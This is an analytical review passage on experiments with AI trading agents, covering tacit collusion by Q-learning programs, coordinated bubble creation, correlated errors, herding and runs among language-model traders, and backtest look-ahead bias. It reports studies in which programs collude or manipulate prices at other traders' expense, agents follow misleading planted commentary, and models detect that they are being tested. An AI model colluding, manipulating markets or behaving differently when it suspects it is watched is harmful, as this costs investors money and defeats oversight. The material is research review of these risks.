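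The programs do this because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose a program's estimate of the value of an aggressive order, called its Q-value, is 1,080, and its estimate for a cautious order is 1,079.8. Noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the program, which pushes up the price it pays and turns its usual profit of 54 into a loss of 20. The estimate for the aggressive order falls to 1,079.3. The program now chooses the cautious order and rarely tries the aggressive one again, so the estimate stays low.

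An equally lucky round, with a profit of 128, would raise the aggressive entry to 1,080.7. But the program would then keep placing aggressive orders, and ordinary rounds would bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. The effect is strongest for aggressive orders, because a larger order loses more when the price moves against it. Both programs end up trading too conservatively, and each benefits because the other does too.

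Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and collusion through the price trigger "artificial intelligence". Further results support the distinction. Setting the programs to put more weight on future profits strengthens collusion in the low-noise market, as expected if they are avoiding punishment, but has little effect in the high-noise one. More noise weakens price-trigger collusion and strengthens collusion through artificial stupidity.

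The stupid kind looks fragile, because a program that learns more carefully can exploit a timid rival. The researchers gave the programs different forgetting rates in the high-noise market, where a lower rate means slower but more accurate learning:

| Forgetting rates | Δ of first program | Δ of second program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

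This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the second firm does, the first earns more with the careful program, but if both firms upgrade, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues reply that programs able to choose their own forgetting rates learned to keep them high, in effect colluding to stay crude. But in a trading firm, engineers choose the settings, and they have a clear incentive to build a better program than their rivals have.

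At moderate noise, neither mechanism works well. The price is too noisy to reveal a rival's trades reliably, but losses from bad luck are too small to steer the programs away from aggressive orders. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a later paper by Goldstein, one of the three economists, describes collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle". The original results are less clear-cut, since average profits dip at moderate noise but stay above the competitive level throughout.

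### Programs that plan ahead

The programs described so far only hold back from trading on good information. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later study by the same economists, examines programs that plan by anticipating how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. It reports that these programs learned to create bubbles together and profit from the collapse.

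The new market includes trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who have limited means to bet against prices that have strayed from fundamental value. In Goldstein's description, when good news raises the fundamental value, the programs buy heavily and push the price above it. Trend-followers join in, and the programs sell to them. The price then falls back to fundamental value. The programs can also do the reverse after bad news, driving the price too low before buying back.

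A simplified example shows why trend-followers matter so much. Suppose every 100,000 shares bought or sold move the price by $1, and news raises a share's value from $50 to $52. Two honest traders could together buy 200,000 shares at an average of $51, hold them until they receive the full value, and make $200,000. Two manipulators instead buy 300,000 shares at an average of $51.50, pushing the price to $53, and then sell them all while trend-followers are buying.

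| Shares trend-followers buy | Manipulators' average selling price | Manipulators' profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $51.50 | $0 |
| 75,000 | $51.88 | $112,500 |
| 150,000 | $52.25 | $225,000 |
| 300,000 | $53.00 | $450,000 |

Manipulation beats honest trading only if trend-followers buy nearly half as many shares as the manipulators did. This fits Dou's finding that the programs settle on destabilising strategies when trend-following is strong. Arbitrageurs must also be weak, because the bubble would never form if they could sell without limit at any price above $52.

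Dou identifies two reasons why working together is harder here than in the first study. First, each manipulator would like to sell at $53 before the other does, and if both expect this, neither has much reason to help inflate the price. Second, punishment is weak, because if a program doesn't do its share of the buying, a large bubble may not form, and then there is no large price movement to set off a penalty. The programs overcame both obstacles with a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating.

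This study is more worrying for market stability, because coordinated bubbles make prices swing further than the news justifies, whereas timid trading makes them slow to reflect it. It also connects two fears about automated prediction, since the programs profit from other people's speculation. The trend-followers in the model may be people or simpler programs, including a saver's agent told to buy whatever has just gone up.

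### Whether "collusion" is the right word

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the first study's use of the word "collusion". Brown argued that collusion means a secret agreement, yet the study's abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent. Brown counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages.

Brown is right about ordinary usage, and the title's broader claim has some merit. Large informed investors have always limited their trading to avoid moving the price against themselves, and nobody calls that collusion. But the competitive benchmark already includes this restraint, which is why the price in the earlier example stops at $52 rather than $53. Dou and colleagues measure only the restraint beyond that. They also define collusion by behaviour, requiring that the traders earn more than they would by competing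 and that each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense.

The word "collusion" suits the low-noise market better than the high-noise one. Programs in the low-noise market respond to a rival's aggressive trading by cutting everyone's profits, as a cartel does, whatever their internal workings. The two programs in the high-noise market are merely bad at estimating the value of large orders, which is not cartel behavior. In a later version of the paper, Dou and colleagues concede that this second mechanism "may not count as collusion" in the terminology of earlier research on pricing programs.

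They argue that this behavior still matters because its effects on profits, liquidity and price informativeness are largely the same whatever the cause. An investor who gets a worse price is no better off if poor learning by the programs caused it. This seems right about the harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. Better learning would remove most of the extra profit in the high-noise market, but it may help the programs collude in the low-noise market.

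Intent matters more in law, where regulators traditionally look for explicit collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the computer scientist Aaron Roth said, "The algorithms definitely are not having drinks with each other." Whether the law can apply to collusion without intent belongs in the discussion of market rules.

### From the simulation to the market

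Goldstein argues that external validity, or whether laboratory results hold in the real world, is much less of a concern in experiments with trading programs than in experiments on people. People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently than they would in the real world, but programs "do not know the difference between the two". In slides on the same research, Goldstein (2026) makes the milder claim that such experiments are "less subject to" the problem.

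An experiment can still mislead even though a Q-learning program won't behave better because economists are watching. The program learns from the simulated market, so the results carry over only if that market resembles a real one in the ways that matter.

The most obvious difference from real markets is the amount of noise trading. By the paper's formulas, a program's typical order in the main low-noise market is about 110 units, while a typical noise order is 0.1 units, less than a thousandth as large. Price triggers dominate only while noise orders stay below roughly 3% of a program's order, and few real markets are likely to have so little noise trading. The high-noise market, where noise orders are about as large as a program's, seems more realistic, but collusion there depends on crude learning.

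The results also vary with the programs' settings. Dou and colleagues tried 16 combinations of forgetting rate and exploration schedule in the low-noise market. Δ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was 0.4 or lower in 11 of the 16, though they describe collusive profits as robustly high. With two traders, a Δ of 0.3 means profits less than 4% above the competitive level. But letting the programs observe more of the market's history strengthened the price triggers, so results from the simple design may understate what better programs could do.

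Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during US trading hours, the shortest run would last more than three years and the longest about 8,500, so nobody could train a program this way with real money. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them, which is a fair answer to the objection about time.

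Another problem is that the two programs in the study learned together, each adapting to the other over millions of rounds. Rival firms would train theirs separately, and the resulting strategies might not match. In 2022, Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this with programs that set product prices, and found that collusion broke down when the programs faced rivals they had not trained with. A similar test with trading programs would be more informative than further runs of the original experiment. Programs that different firms buy from the same vendor might collude more easily in such a test, which is another reason to worry about shared suppliers.

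Dou and colleagues tested up to nine programs and found that collusion tends to weaken as more take part, but the potential gain from colluding also grows. By their formulas, nine competitors would move the price nine-tenths of the way to its true value, while a cartel of any size would move it only halfway. A perfect cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times the competitive profit, so even a Δ of 0.3 would mean profits about 53% higher than under competition. In Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, high profits attract newcomers and then shrink, but that can't happen in this study because the number of informed traders is fixed.

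Other evidence gives some support to the idea that trading programs can learn to collude. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo simulated market makers that use Q-learning, which also learned to charge more than the competitive price. The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. But that software can detect a rival's price cut at once because petrol stations display their prices on large signs, whereas a trading program has to infer its rivals' orders from a price that many others are also moving.

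## Experiments with language models as traders

The Q-learning programs described so far started with an empty table and learned everything from one simulated market. A language model has already been trained on textbooks, news archives and accounts of past crashes, so it can trade plausibly from the first round. But rival companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models could share blind spots. Researchers have therefore put language models into laboratory markets to see how similarly they trade. Some results seem to conflict, mainly because "similar" can mean several things.

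### How closely models agree

The theory of shared forecasts depends on how correlated the forecasters' errors are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

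They then removed the part of each trade that the gap between value and price explained. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and a model usually buys 12 shares for every $10 of gap. That rule predicts an order of 24 shares, so if the model buys only 18, the unexplained part is −6 shares. Two models are correlated in this sense if they tend to deviate from their own rules in the same direction in the same scenarios.

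Ross and colleagues compared seven models in 21 pairs, regressing each pair's correlation on the two models' average capability and on whether the same company made both. They used two non-financial measures of capability: scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable pairs were more correlated on both measures (t = 4.88 with exam scores and 3.94 with ratings), and the regressions explained 58% and 48% of the variation between pairs. Sharing a maker had no significant effect (p = 0.28 and 0.39). If this result holds up, requiring firms to buy from different vendors would achieve little, because the best models from rival companies would still be correlated.

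The correlation was also large. The unexplained part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. The formula for correlated errors then gives an average correlation of about 0.48. Averaging an unlimited number of these models would cut the typical error by less than a third, while averaging eight independent models would cut it by nearly two-thirds.

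These unexplained trades are not all mistakes. A model that buys less when analysts are gloomy may be responding sensibly, and since every model saw the same analysts' views, some agreement is what anyone would expect. The sample is small too. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one very weak model could produce much of the slope, and the pairs are not separate pieces of evidence in the way that an ordinary regression assumes. The two capability measures also disagree about some models. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano has the third-highest rating on the paper's list and the second-lowest exam score. (That list has eight models, although the text counts seven.)

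Higher correlation between models' trades does not necessarily mean higher risk. The error that remains after averaging many models' trades is the correlation multiplied by the variance. Suppose two weak models share a bias that contributes 0.010 to the variance of their trades, while random inconsistency contributes another 0.030. Their correlation is 0.010 ÷ 0.040 = 0.25. Two stronger models with the same bias but only 0.007 of inconsistency have a correlation of 0.59. In a market with many models of either kind, the remaining error would be 0.010. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that greater capability can raise the correlation and lower the variance at once, but they report the remaining error only for all the models together. Their central claim, that better models can make a system riskier, therefore needs separate measurements of this error for weaker and stronger models, which they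 have not yet published.

### A market that follows the commentary

Ross and colleagues next built a market for a single share. Its true value was $100 for the first third of a 100-round session, then jumped to $120, then fell to $90. Language-model traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. Noise traders placed random orders, and a market maker traded with everyone at a 0.5% spread. The price moved in proportion to net buying. Each market contained only one type of language model, and the researchers ran each set-up five times.

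Tracking error, the average distance between price and value, fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders, for all three models tested. This is reassuring but hardly surprising, since the agents received an estimate of the true value, which no real trader gets, and only had to buy below it and sell above it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously.

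| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

In the last experiment, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting, and the models still tracked value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments said that the estimate of value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Tracking error then rose with the share of language models. In markets made up only of language models, it reached five to seven times the level in markets made up only of noise traders.

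An agent that believed the misleading commentary would value a $120 share at $84–90, so at a price of $100 it would sell when it should have bought. When the comments were generic, every order pushed the price towards its true value. When they were misleading, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet.

The direction of this result is clear, but its size is puzzling. If noise traders kept the price near $100, the average error would be about $10. If agents followed the commentary exactly, the error would be about $28, less than three times as large. An error five to seven times as large suggests that prices fell well below even the commentary's estimates, and with only three runs of each set-up it's hard to tell why.

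The result is also limited as evidence about correlated reasoning. All the agents read the same comments, so their errors had to be correlated, whatever the models were like. No market mixed different models, so the experiment could not show whether the agreement measured in the 64 scenarios would affect prices. The experiment also did not test human traders with the same unanimous advice. Because the comments contained an instruction, the agents were partly obeying it, which makes their response a security problem as well as a forecasting problem.

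The experiment shows how much depends on a common source of information. An error in one popular news feed could reach thousands of agents, and programs as well as human fraudsters could plant misleading information. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The trader learned to use the posts to mislead another program that traded on the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

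### Copying others and reasoning alike

Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, ran an experiment that seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they gave language models a test that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had given to 32 finance professionals in 2009. News makes an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, white or blue, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and everyone's earlier trades, and they state in advance what they would do with each signal. Then one trader trades, and a market maker adjusts the price.

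Hansen and Lee called a decision rational if the trader would buy on a white signal and sell on a blue one, and herding if the trader would follow the majority of earlier trades whatever the signal. In the first version of the test, everyone knew that there had been news. In the second, the chance of news was only 15%, and the market maker didn't know whether there had been any.

| | Professionals | Average of four models | Range across models |
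|---|---|---|---|
| News certain: followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 37–98% |
| News certain: herded | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| News uncertain: followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 89–100% |
| News uncertain: herded | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The averages leave out a good deal. When news was certain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro followed their signals less often than the professionals did, mostly because they traded when the signal was one colour and did nothing when it was the other. Like the models, the professionals hardly herded. A clearer difference is that the professionals refused to trade, whatever the signal, in 12% of decisions when news was certain and 16.5% when it was uncertain, while the models almost never did.

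The models' independence was also partly a failure of reasoning. When the market maker is unsure whether there has been news, the price moves too little after each trade, so earlier trades contain information that the price does not. An informed trader knows that 95% of the other traders are informed too, and that the rest buy, sell or do nothing at random. The chance of seeing a buy order is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.68 if the asset is worth 100, and 0.30 if it is worth nothing. For the informed trader, each buy therefore multiplies the odds of a high value by 0.68 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.26. The market maker thinks only 14% of trades are informed, so it multiplies the odds by just 1.17.

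In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, a net of three buys. The price had risen from 50 to 62, but for an informed trader the odds of a high value were 2.26³, or 11.5 to 1. A blue signal reduced those odds to about 5 to 1, which still made the asset worth 83 on average, so the right decision was to buy whatever the signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 after a blue signal, and chose to sell for 62.

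When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from about 4 to 15. This seems the more important result for real markets, because a trading firm would certainly tune its agents for profit, and following the crowd was often profitable in the experimental market. Herding can bring information into prices faster, but it can also move the whole market in the wrong direction when the first few traders are wrong.

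The two experiments measured different things. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hansen and Lee distinguished copying from the worry that traders who use similar models will act alike. Each of their agents received a private signal, so agents that reasoned identically would still trade differently whenever their signals differed. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same information, so agents that reasoned identically made the same trade.

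Language models can herd less than people and still fail together more often if they rely on the same signal. Suppose 100 traders all follow their signals, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 70 traders are right, and the majority is almost never wrong. If all 100 receive the same signal, the whole market is wrong 30% of the time, even though no trader copies another.

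Which case is more realistic depends on the trader. A hedge fund that buys its own satellite images has something like a private signal, while a saver's agent reads the same headlines as everyone else's, which is closer to the market that Ross and colleagues built. Agents may also copy opinions more readily than they copy trades. Ren and colleagues cite Fin-Bias, a study in which models repeated analysts' ratings that researchers had put in the models' instructions.

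### When everyone has the best model

Similar reasoning among models also affects unfair advantage, because an edge may disappear once rivals have it too. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this in the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. The game is a simplified model of a crowded trade.

Suppose 100 agents play, and weaker models choose A 60% of the time. Stronger models notice this and choose B 80% of the time.

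| Strong models | Agents on A | Agents on B | Strong models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | most win |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | no advantage |
| 40 | 44 | 56 | most lose |

The strong models read the crowd correctly in every row. They lose in the last one because they have become the crowd.

Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single agent with the stronger model had a small, noisy advantage. The advantage disappeared with two or three such agents, and with six the stronger model did worse than the weaker one. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number to vary its choices, but few choices followed the number and the advantage did not return. The experiment was tiny and tested only one pair of models. The same reversal also occurred in a control where the strong players shared a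 rule that ignored the crowd. The losses may therefore show only that the strong models moved together, and be little help in judging whether they had read the crowd.

People seem better than language models at avoiding making the same choice as each other. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that paired each of 16 language models with a copy of itself and rewarded the two for choosing differently. The copies still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

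All this makes access to a leading model a poor candidate for a lasting unfair advantage, compared with private data or faster connections.

### Runs on a fund

Investors in a run on an investment fund each want to do what the others do, unlike players in the minority game, who win by making the less common choice. Banks deciding whether to sell before their rivals are in the same position as these investors. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learning programs with language models in such a run.

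Suppose 100 investors have $1 each in a fund, and anyone who leaves early gets $1 back. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets quickly, and it takes $1.25 of assets to raise each dollar. If 60 investors leave, the fund sells $75 of assets and has $25 left for the other 40, or 62.5 cents each. The remaining assets then grow or shrink. The table shows what an investor gets by staying, to compare with the $1 for leaving.

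| Change in assets | Nobody else leaves | 60 others leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | $0.90 | $0.56 | leave |
| +40% | $1.40 | $0.88 | do what the others do |
| +70% | $1.70 | $1.06 | stay |

When returns were certain, both kinds of AI investor, Q-learning programs and language models, correctly left the fund if its prospects were very bad and stayed if they were very good. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs all left below a certain level of prospects and all stayed above it, while some language models left and others stayed.

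The Q-learning programs did much worse once the fund could default. They all left even when its prospects were strong, because after some defaults they no longer stayed often enough to learn that staying usually paid. The same learning bias made Dou and colleagues' programs too cautious in a noisy market. It is called the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then never sits on a cold one either.

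Caution raised the programs' profits at other people's expense in the trading market, but here it leaves all the programs worse off and causes a run that the fund's prospects don't justify.

The language models did not learn from repeated losses, so a few unlucky defaults could not deter them. They calculated the average payoff and treated a risky fund much like a safe one with the same average. They were weaker at predicting what the others would do. Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the investors' written reasoning, and found that identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about one another. In the middle range either expectation can prove right, and the instructions favoured neither.

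*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' own summary, treats this unpredictability as a risk in itself. But a split can be much less harmful than a full run. If 30 investors leave the fund in the example and its assets then grow by 40%, those who stay still get $1.25. The fund's manager has the harder problem of not knowing how much cash to keep ready.

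Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects removed most of the disagreement. In theory, an investor whose estimate is close to the level at which staying is always best can infer that some others probably have higher estimates and will stay. That makes staying safer at slightly lower estimates too, and the same reasoning repeats until it reaches a single cut-off above which investors stay. The language models behaved roughly as this theory predicts, but the Q-learning programs still left too often when given private estimates.

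Anand and colleagues found that copies of one model disagreed, while Ross and colleagues found that models from rival companies agreed. The designs of the experiments may explain the difference. Most of the scenarios Ross's team used had a better and a worse answer, while the middle range of the fund game has two equally good ones. Ross's team also averaged five answers per scenario, which would hide the kind of disagreement that Anand's team observed. A market full of language models could therefore be predictable on ordinary days and erratic in a panic, when each investor's best move depends on everyone else's.

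### Bubbles around a known value

Language models can also create bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built an open-source simulated stock market in which language models played set roles, such as value investor, market maker or momentum trader (who buys what has recently risen). The models kept to their roles, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Similar instructions also led to correlated trading, a result that Ren and colleagues highlight. Agents can therefore trade alike because of their users' instructions as well as their underlying models. If a broker offers a short menu of ready-made strategies, for example, thousands of customers may give their agents nearly the same instructions.

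Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a cleaner test of bubbles, based on a 1988 experiment with people by Vernon Smith and colleagues. Twenty agents traded shares of a single stock for 20 rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The fundamental value was therefore 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout, which the agents were told in their instructions. The agents could not borrow or sell short.

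Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, first in markets where all the agents used the same model and then in markets where the agents were split between two. The table covers eight of the models and gives the typical distance (root mean square) between the price and 14.

| Model | Same-model market | Mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
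| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |

Some models priced the share almost perfectly, while others were typically wrong by about three-quarters of its value. Newer versions of Llama and Gemini did far better than older ones, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than 3.5, so newer models don't reliably prevent bubbles. Mixing models usually improved markets that priced the share badly and worsened those that priced it well. A regulator who encouraged diversity would therefore reduce the risk of severe mispricing, but would sometimes turn a good market into a mediocre one.

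The agents' instructions gave the share's value, but a trader who knows the value may still overpay if someone else might pay even more. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, agents mainly had to compare a price with a value. In this experiment, the agents' own bids set the price, and they had to forecast one another. In theory, good forecasts may stop calming a market under these conditions. After a 10% rise in the price, agents raised their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds by 4 to 6 percentage points. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do.

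The language models' written plans show why some of them bought. Ouyang and Sui had another model score the plans for 20 kinds of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, scores for buying an overpriced share to resell it rose by about 0.2, and scores for following the trend rose by almost as much. This is the clearest experimental sign of excessive speculation by language models, although even a price of 15 counts as a bubble in this test.

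Changing the agents' instructions changed the bubbles. The figures, which appear to be average prices, were 17 with the ordinary instructions, about 22 when every agent was told to chase trends, and about 15.4 when every agent was told to focus on fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions of this kind in commercial trading agents. The idea is simple and worth testing, but in the experiment the instructions could also state the correct value. In a real market, agents would have to estimate it, and if they all used similar estimates, the remedy for trend-following would bring back correlated errors.

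### From play money to real money

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that use language models with managers that follow fixed rules, in the same simulated market. According to its poster, the partners want to identify what makes agents' decisions correlated, see whether stress amplifies the effect, and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. In August the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had reported no results. The comparison with fixed rules will be useful because most experiments so far have compared language models with people, with random traders or with one another.

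Even a more elaborate simulation would not show whether agents behave the same way with real money. A language model can read in its instructions that it is in an experiment, and Ouyang and Sui told their agents that the market was simulated. Goldstein's defence of experiments on trading programs, that programs cannot tell a laboratory from a market, therefore holds for a Q-learning table but not for a language model. Even when they are not told, recent models often infer that they are probably being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

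A model's suspicion that it is in an experiment could bias the results in either direction. A model that recognises a textbook experiment may give the textbook answer, but trade less sensibly when it doesn't recognise the situation. Or it may treat the exercise as a game and take risks it would avoid with someone's savings. In the misleading-commentary experiment, an agent that recognised an artificial market might reasonably have taken eight unanimous comments as part of the rules, whereas a deployed agent might have looked for a second source.

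Hansen and Lee varied the stakes they described to the models. When they said that each point was worth a million pounds instead of nothing, the share of rational decisions fell only from 97% to 95%. This suggests that stated stakes matter little, but the amount may have had little effect because the models treated the money as fictional.

The researchers also found that the colour of a signal could strongly affect the models' decisions. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good. The swap would not have affected a model that had worked out the odds. A model's behaviour in one laboratory market may therefore be a poor guide even to its behaviour in another with different labels.

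Commercial systems also differ from the laboratory agents because firms add risk limits, combine language models with older forecasting programs, and train them further on trading results. Firms replace their models often, and most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best available. These differences make the exact percentages unlikely to apply to current systems. The dependence on shared information seems more likely to persist, because it follows from how correlated errors add up and would arise with any model that treated its input as true.

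Researchers could directly test whether an agent trades the same way in a simulation as it does through a real brokerage account by giving it the same news and prices in both and comparing its orders. They could also apply standard measures of herding to the trades of many live agents, but none of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed had done so.

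## Backtests and live trials: how good the forecasts are and how much risk the models take

The experimenters chose the fundamental value in the laboratory markets, so those markets couldn't show how well a language model forecasts real prices. Developers usually test that with a backtest, which runs a trading rule on past data and adds up the profit it would have made. Backtests are easy to run and can cover decades, but they tend to make a system look better than it is. Language models have added a new reason for this to the older ones.

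### The best of many rules

Suppose a firm tests 200 worthless trading rules and keeps those that pass at the 5% level. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so about 200 × 0.05 = 10 rules will pass. The chance that none passes is less than 1 in 25,000.

The best of the 200 rules will look impressive. Traders often judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, the rule's yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by the volatility of its returns. In a five-year backtest, the luckiest of 200 independent worthless rules will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, more than twice the long-run figure for the US stock market.

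The firm can protect itself by demanding stronger evidence as it tries more rules. If it divides the 5% threshold by 200, the chance that at least one worthless rule passes is about 5%. But a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, would then pass a five-year test only 11% of the time, compared with 72% under the undivided threshold. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, is a more refined adjustment for the number of attempts. Ren and colleagues found no such adjustment in the trading-agent studies they reviewed.

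Developers who use language models can easily test many rules without noticing. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the start-up prepared six models for Alpha Arena, its public trading contest. Seemingly trivial changes to the prompts had large effects on the models' trades. The developers revised the prompts many times, and each revision is in effect another rule. A developer who tries 20 prompts on each of five models has tested 100 rules, even if the published paper describes only one.

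The choice of stocks can mislead in the same way, because a backtest on companies that are prominent today leaves out those that failed (survivorship bias). Xia and colleagues found reported controls for this bias in 48 of the 80 trading systems they examined most closely. FINSABER, a study that Ren and colleagues review, noted that earlier tests had used only three to eight stocks over a few months. It tested language-model strategies on more than 100 stocks over 20 years, and most of the reported advantage disappeared.

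### When the model has read the outcome

A backtest has look-ahead bias when it uses information that nobody had at the time. Researchers have long known to keep future prices out of the data, but a language model can still introduce later information through its training data. A model built in 2025, for example, was trained on text about the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only each figure's name and date. The model gave some levels of the S&P 500 index exactly for dates before its training cutoff in October 2023, but the researchers found no such recall for later dates.

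Researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards, so the instruction made no visible difference. Its accuracy after its real training cutoff was 40%, although this is based on only a few quarters. A lower score after 2010 would not have been strong evidence that the instruction worked, because the model might have been imitating a less informed forecaster.

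Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how far such memories improve forecasts. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given date, without supplying any news, and allowed the answer "unknown". Their recall score is the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". In July 2020, for example, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The model, given only the company's name and the date, assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up".

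The researchers then had the model forecast returns from headlines. A verdict one step more favorable, such as positive rather than neutral, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the recall score was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

This link disappeared after the model's cutoff in December 2023, as memorisation would imply. But recall scores were close to zero by then, so they varied too little to show a link clearly. The model may also remember dramatic dates best, and headlines matter more on those dates, which could explain the link. The model's answers to the recall question, which it gave without seeing any headline, predicted returns by themselves (t = 3.53), and this is stronger evidence of memorisation.

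### Keeping the outcome out

Hiding company names is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't always work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a furniture company's call with investors after removing names, places, dates and numbers. The model correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also identified every disguised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

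A short headline gives fewer clues to a company's identity. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin found that removing company names from headlines improved backtested returns. General knowledge of a company seemed to hurt the model's predictions more than memory of the outcome helped them. Masking removes both effects, so a change in returns after masking can't measure look-ahead bias by itself.

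Researchers can instead train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Ren and colleagues report that a trading strategy based on one such family, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. So at least 54–62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The true share may be higher, because models trained this way are usually smaller than commercial ones and may forecast less well for that reason.

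The cleanest remedy is to test only on events after the training cutoff. But a new model has almost no such history, and by the time enough has built up, developers have usually moved on to another model. Vendors' stated cutoffs seem safe to use for these tests. According to Ren and colleagues, an audit of six models from 2026 found that their knowledge ended three to six months before the stated date.

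### Why profits shrink after the backtest

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, took five published designs for trading agents, ran all of them on GPT-4o, and compared two half-year periods in which Nasdaq-100 shares rose by similar amounts:

| | Mid-2021 (before the cutoff) | Late 2024 (after the cutoff) |
|---|---|---|
| Market return | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Agents' total return | baseline | 50–72% lower |
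| Agents' Sharpe ratio | baseline | 51–62% lower |

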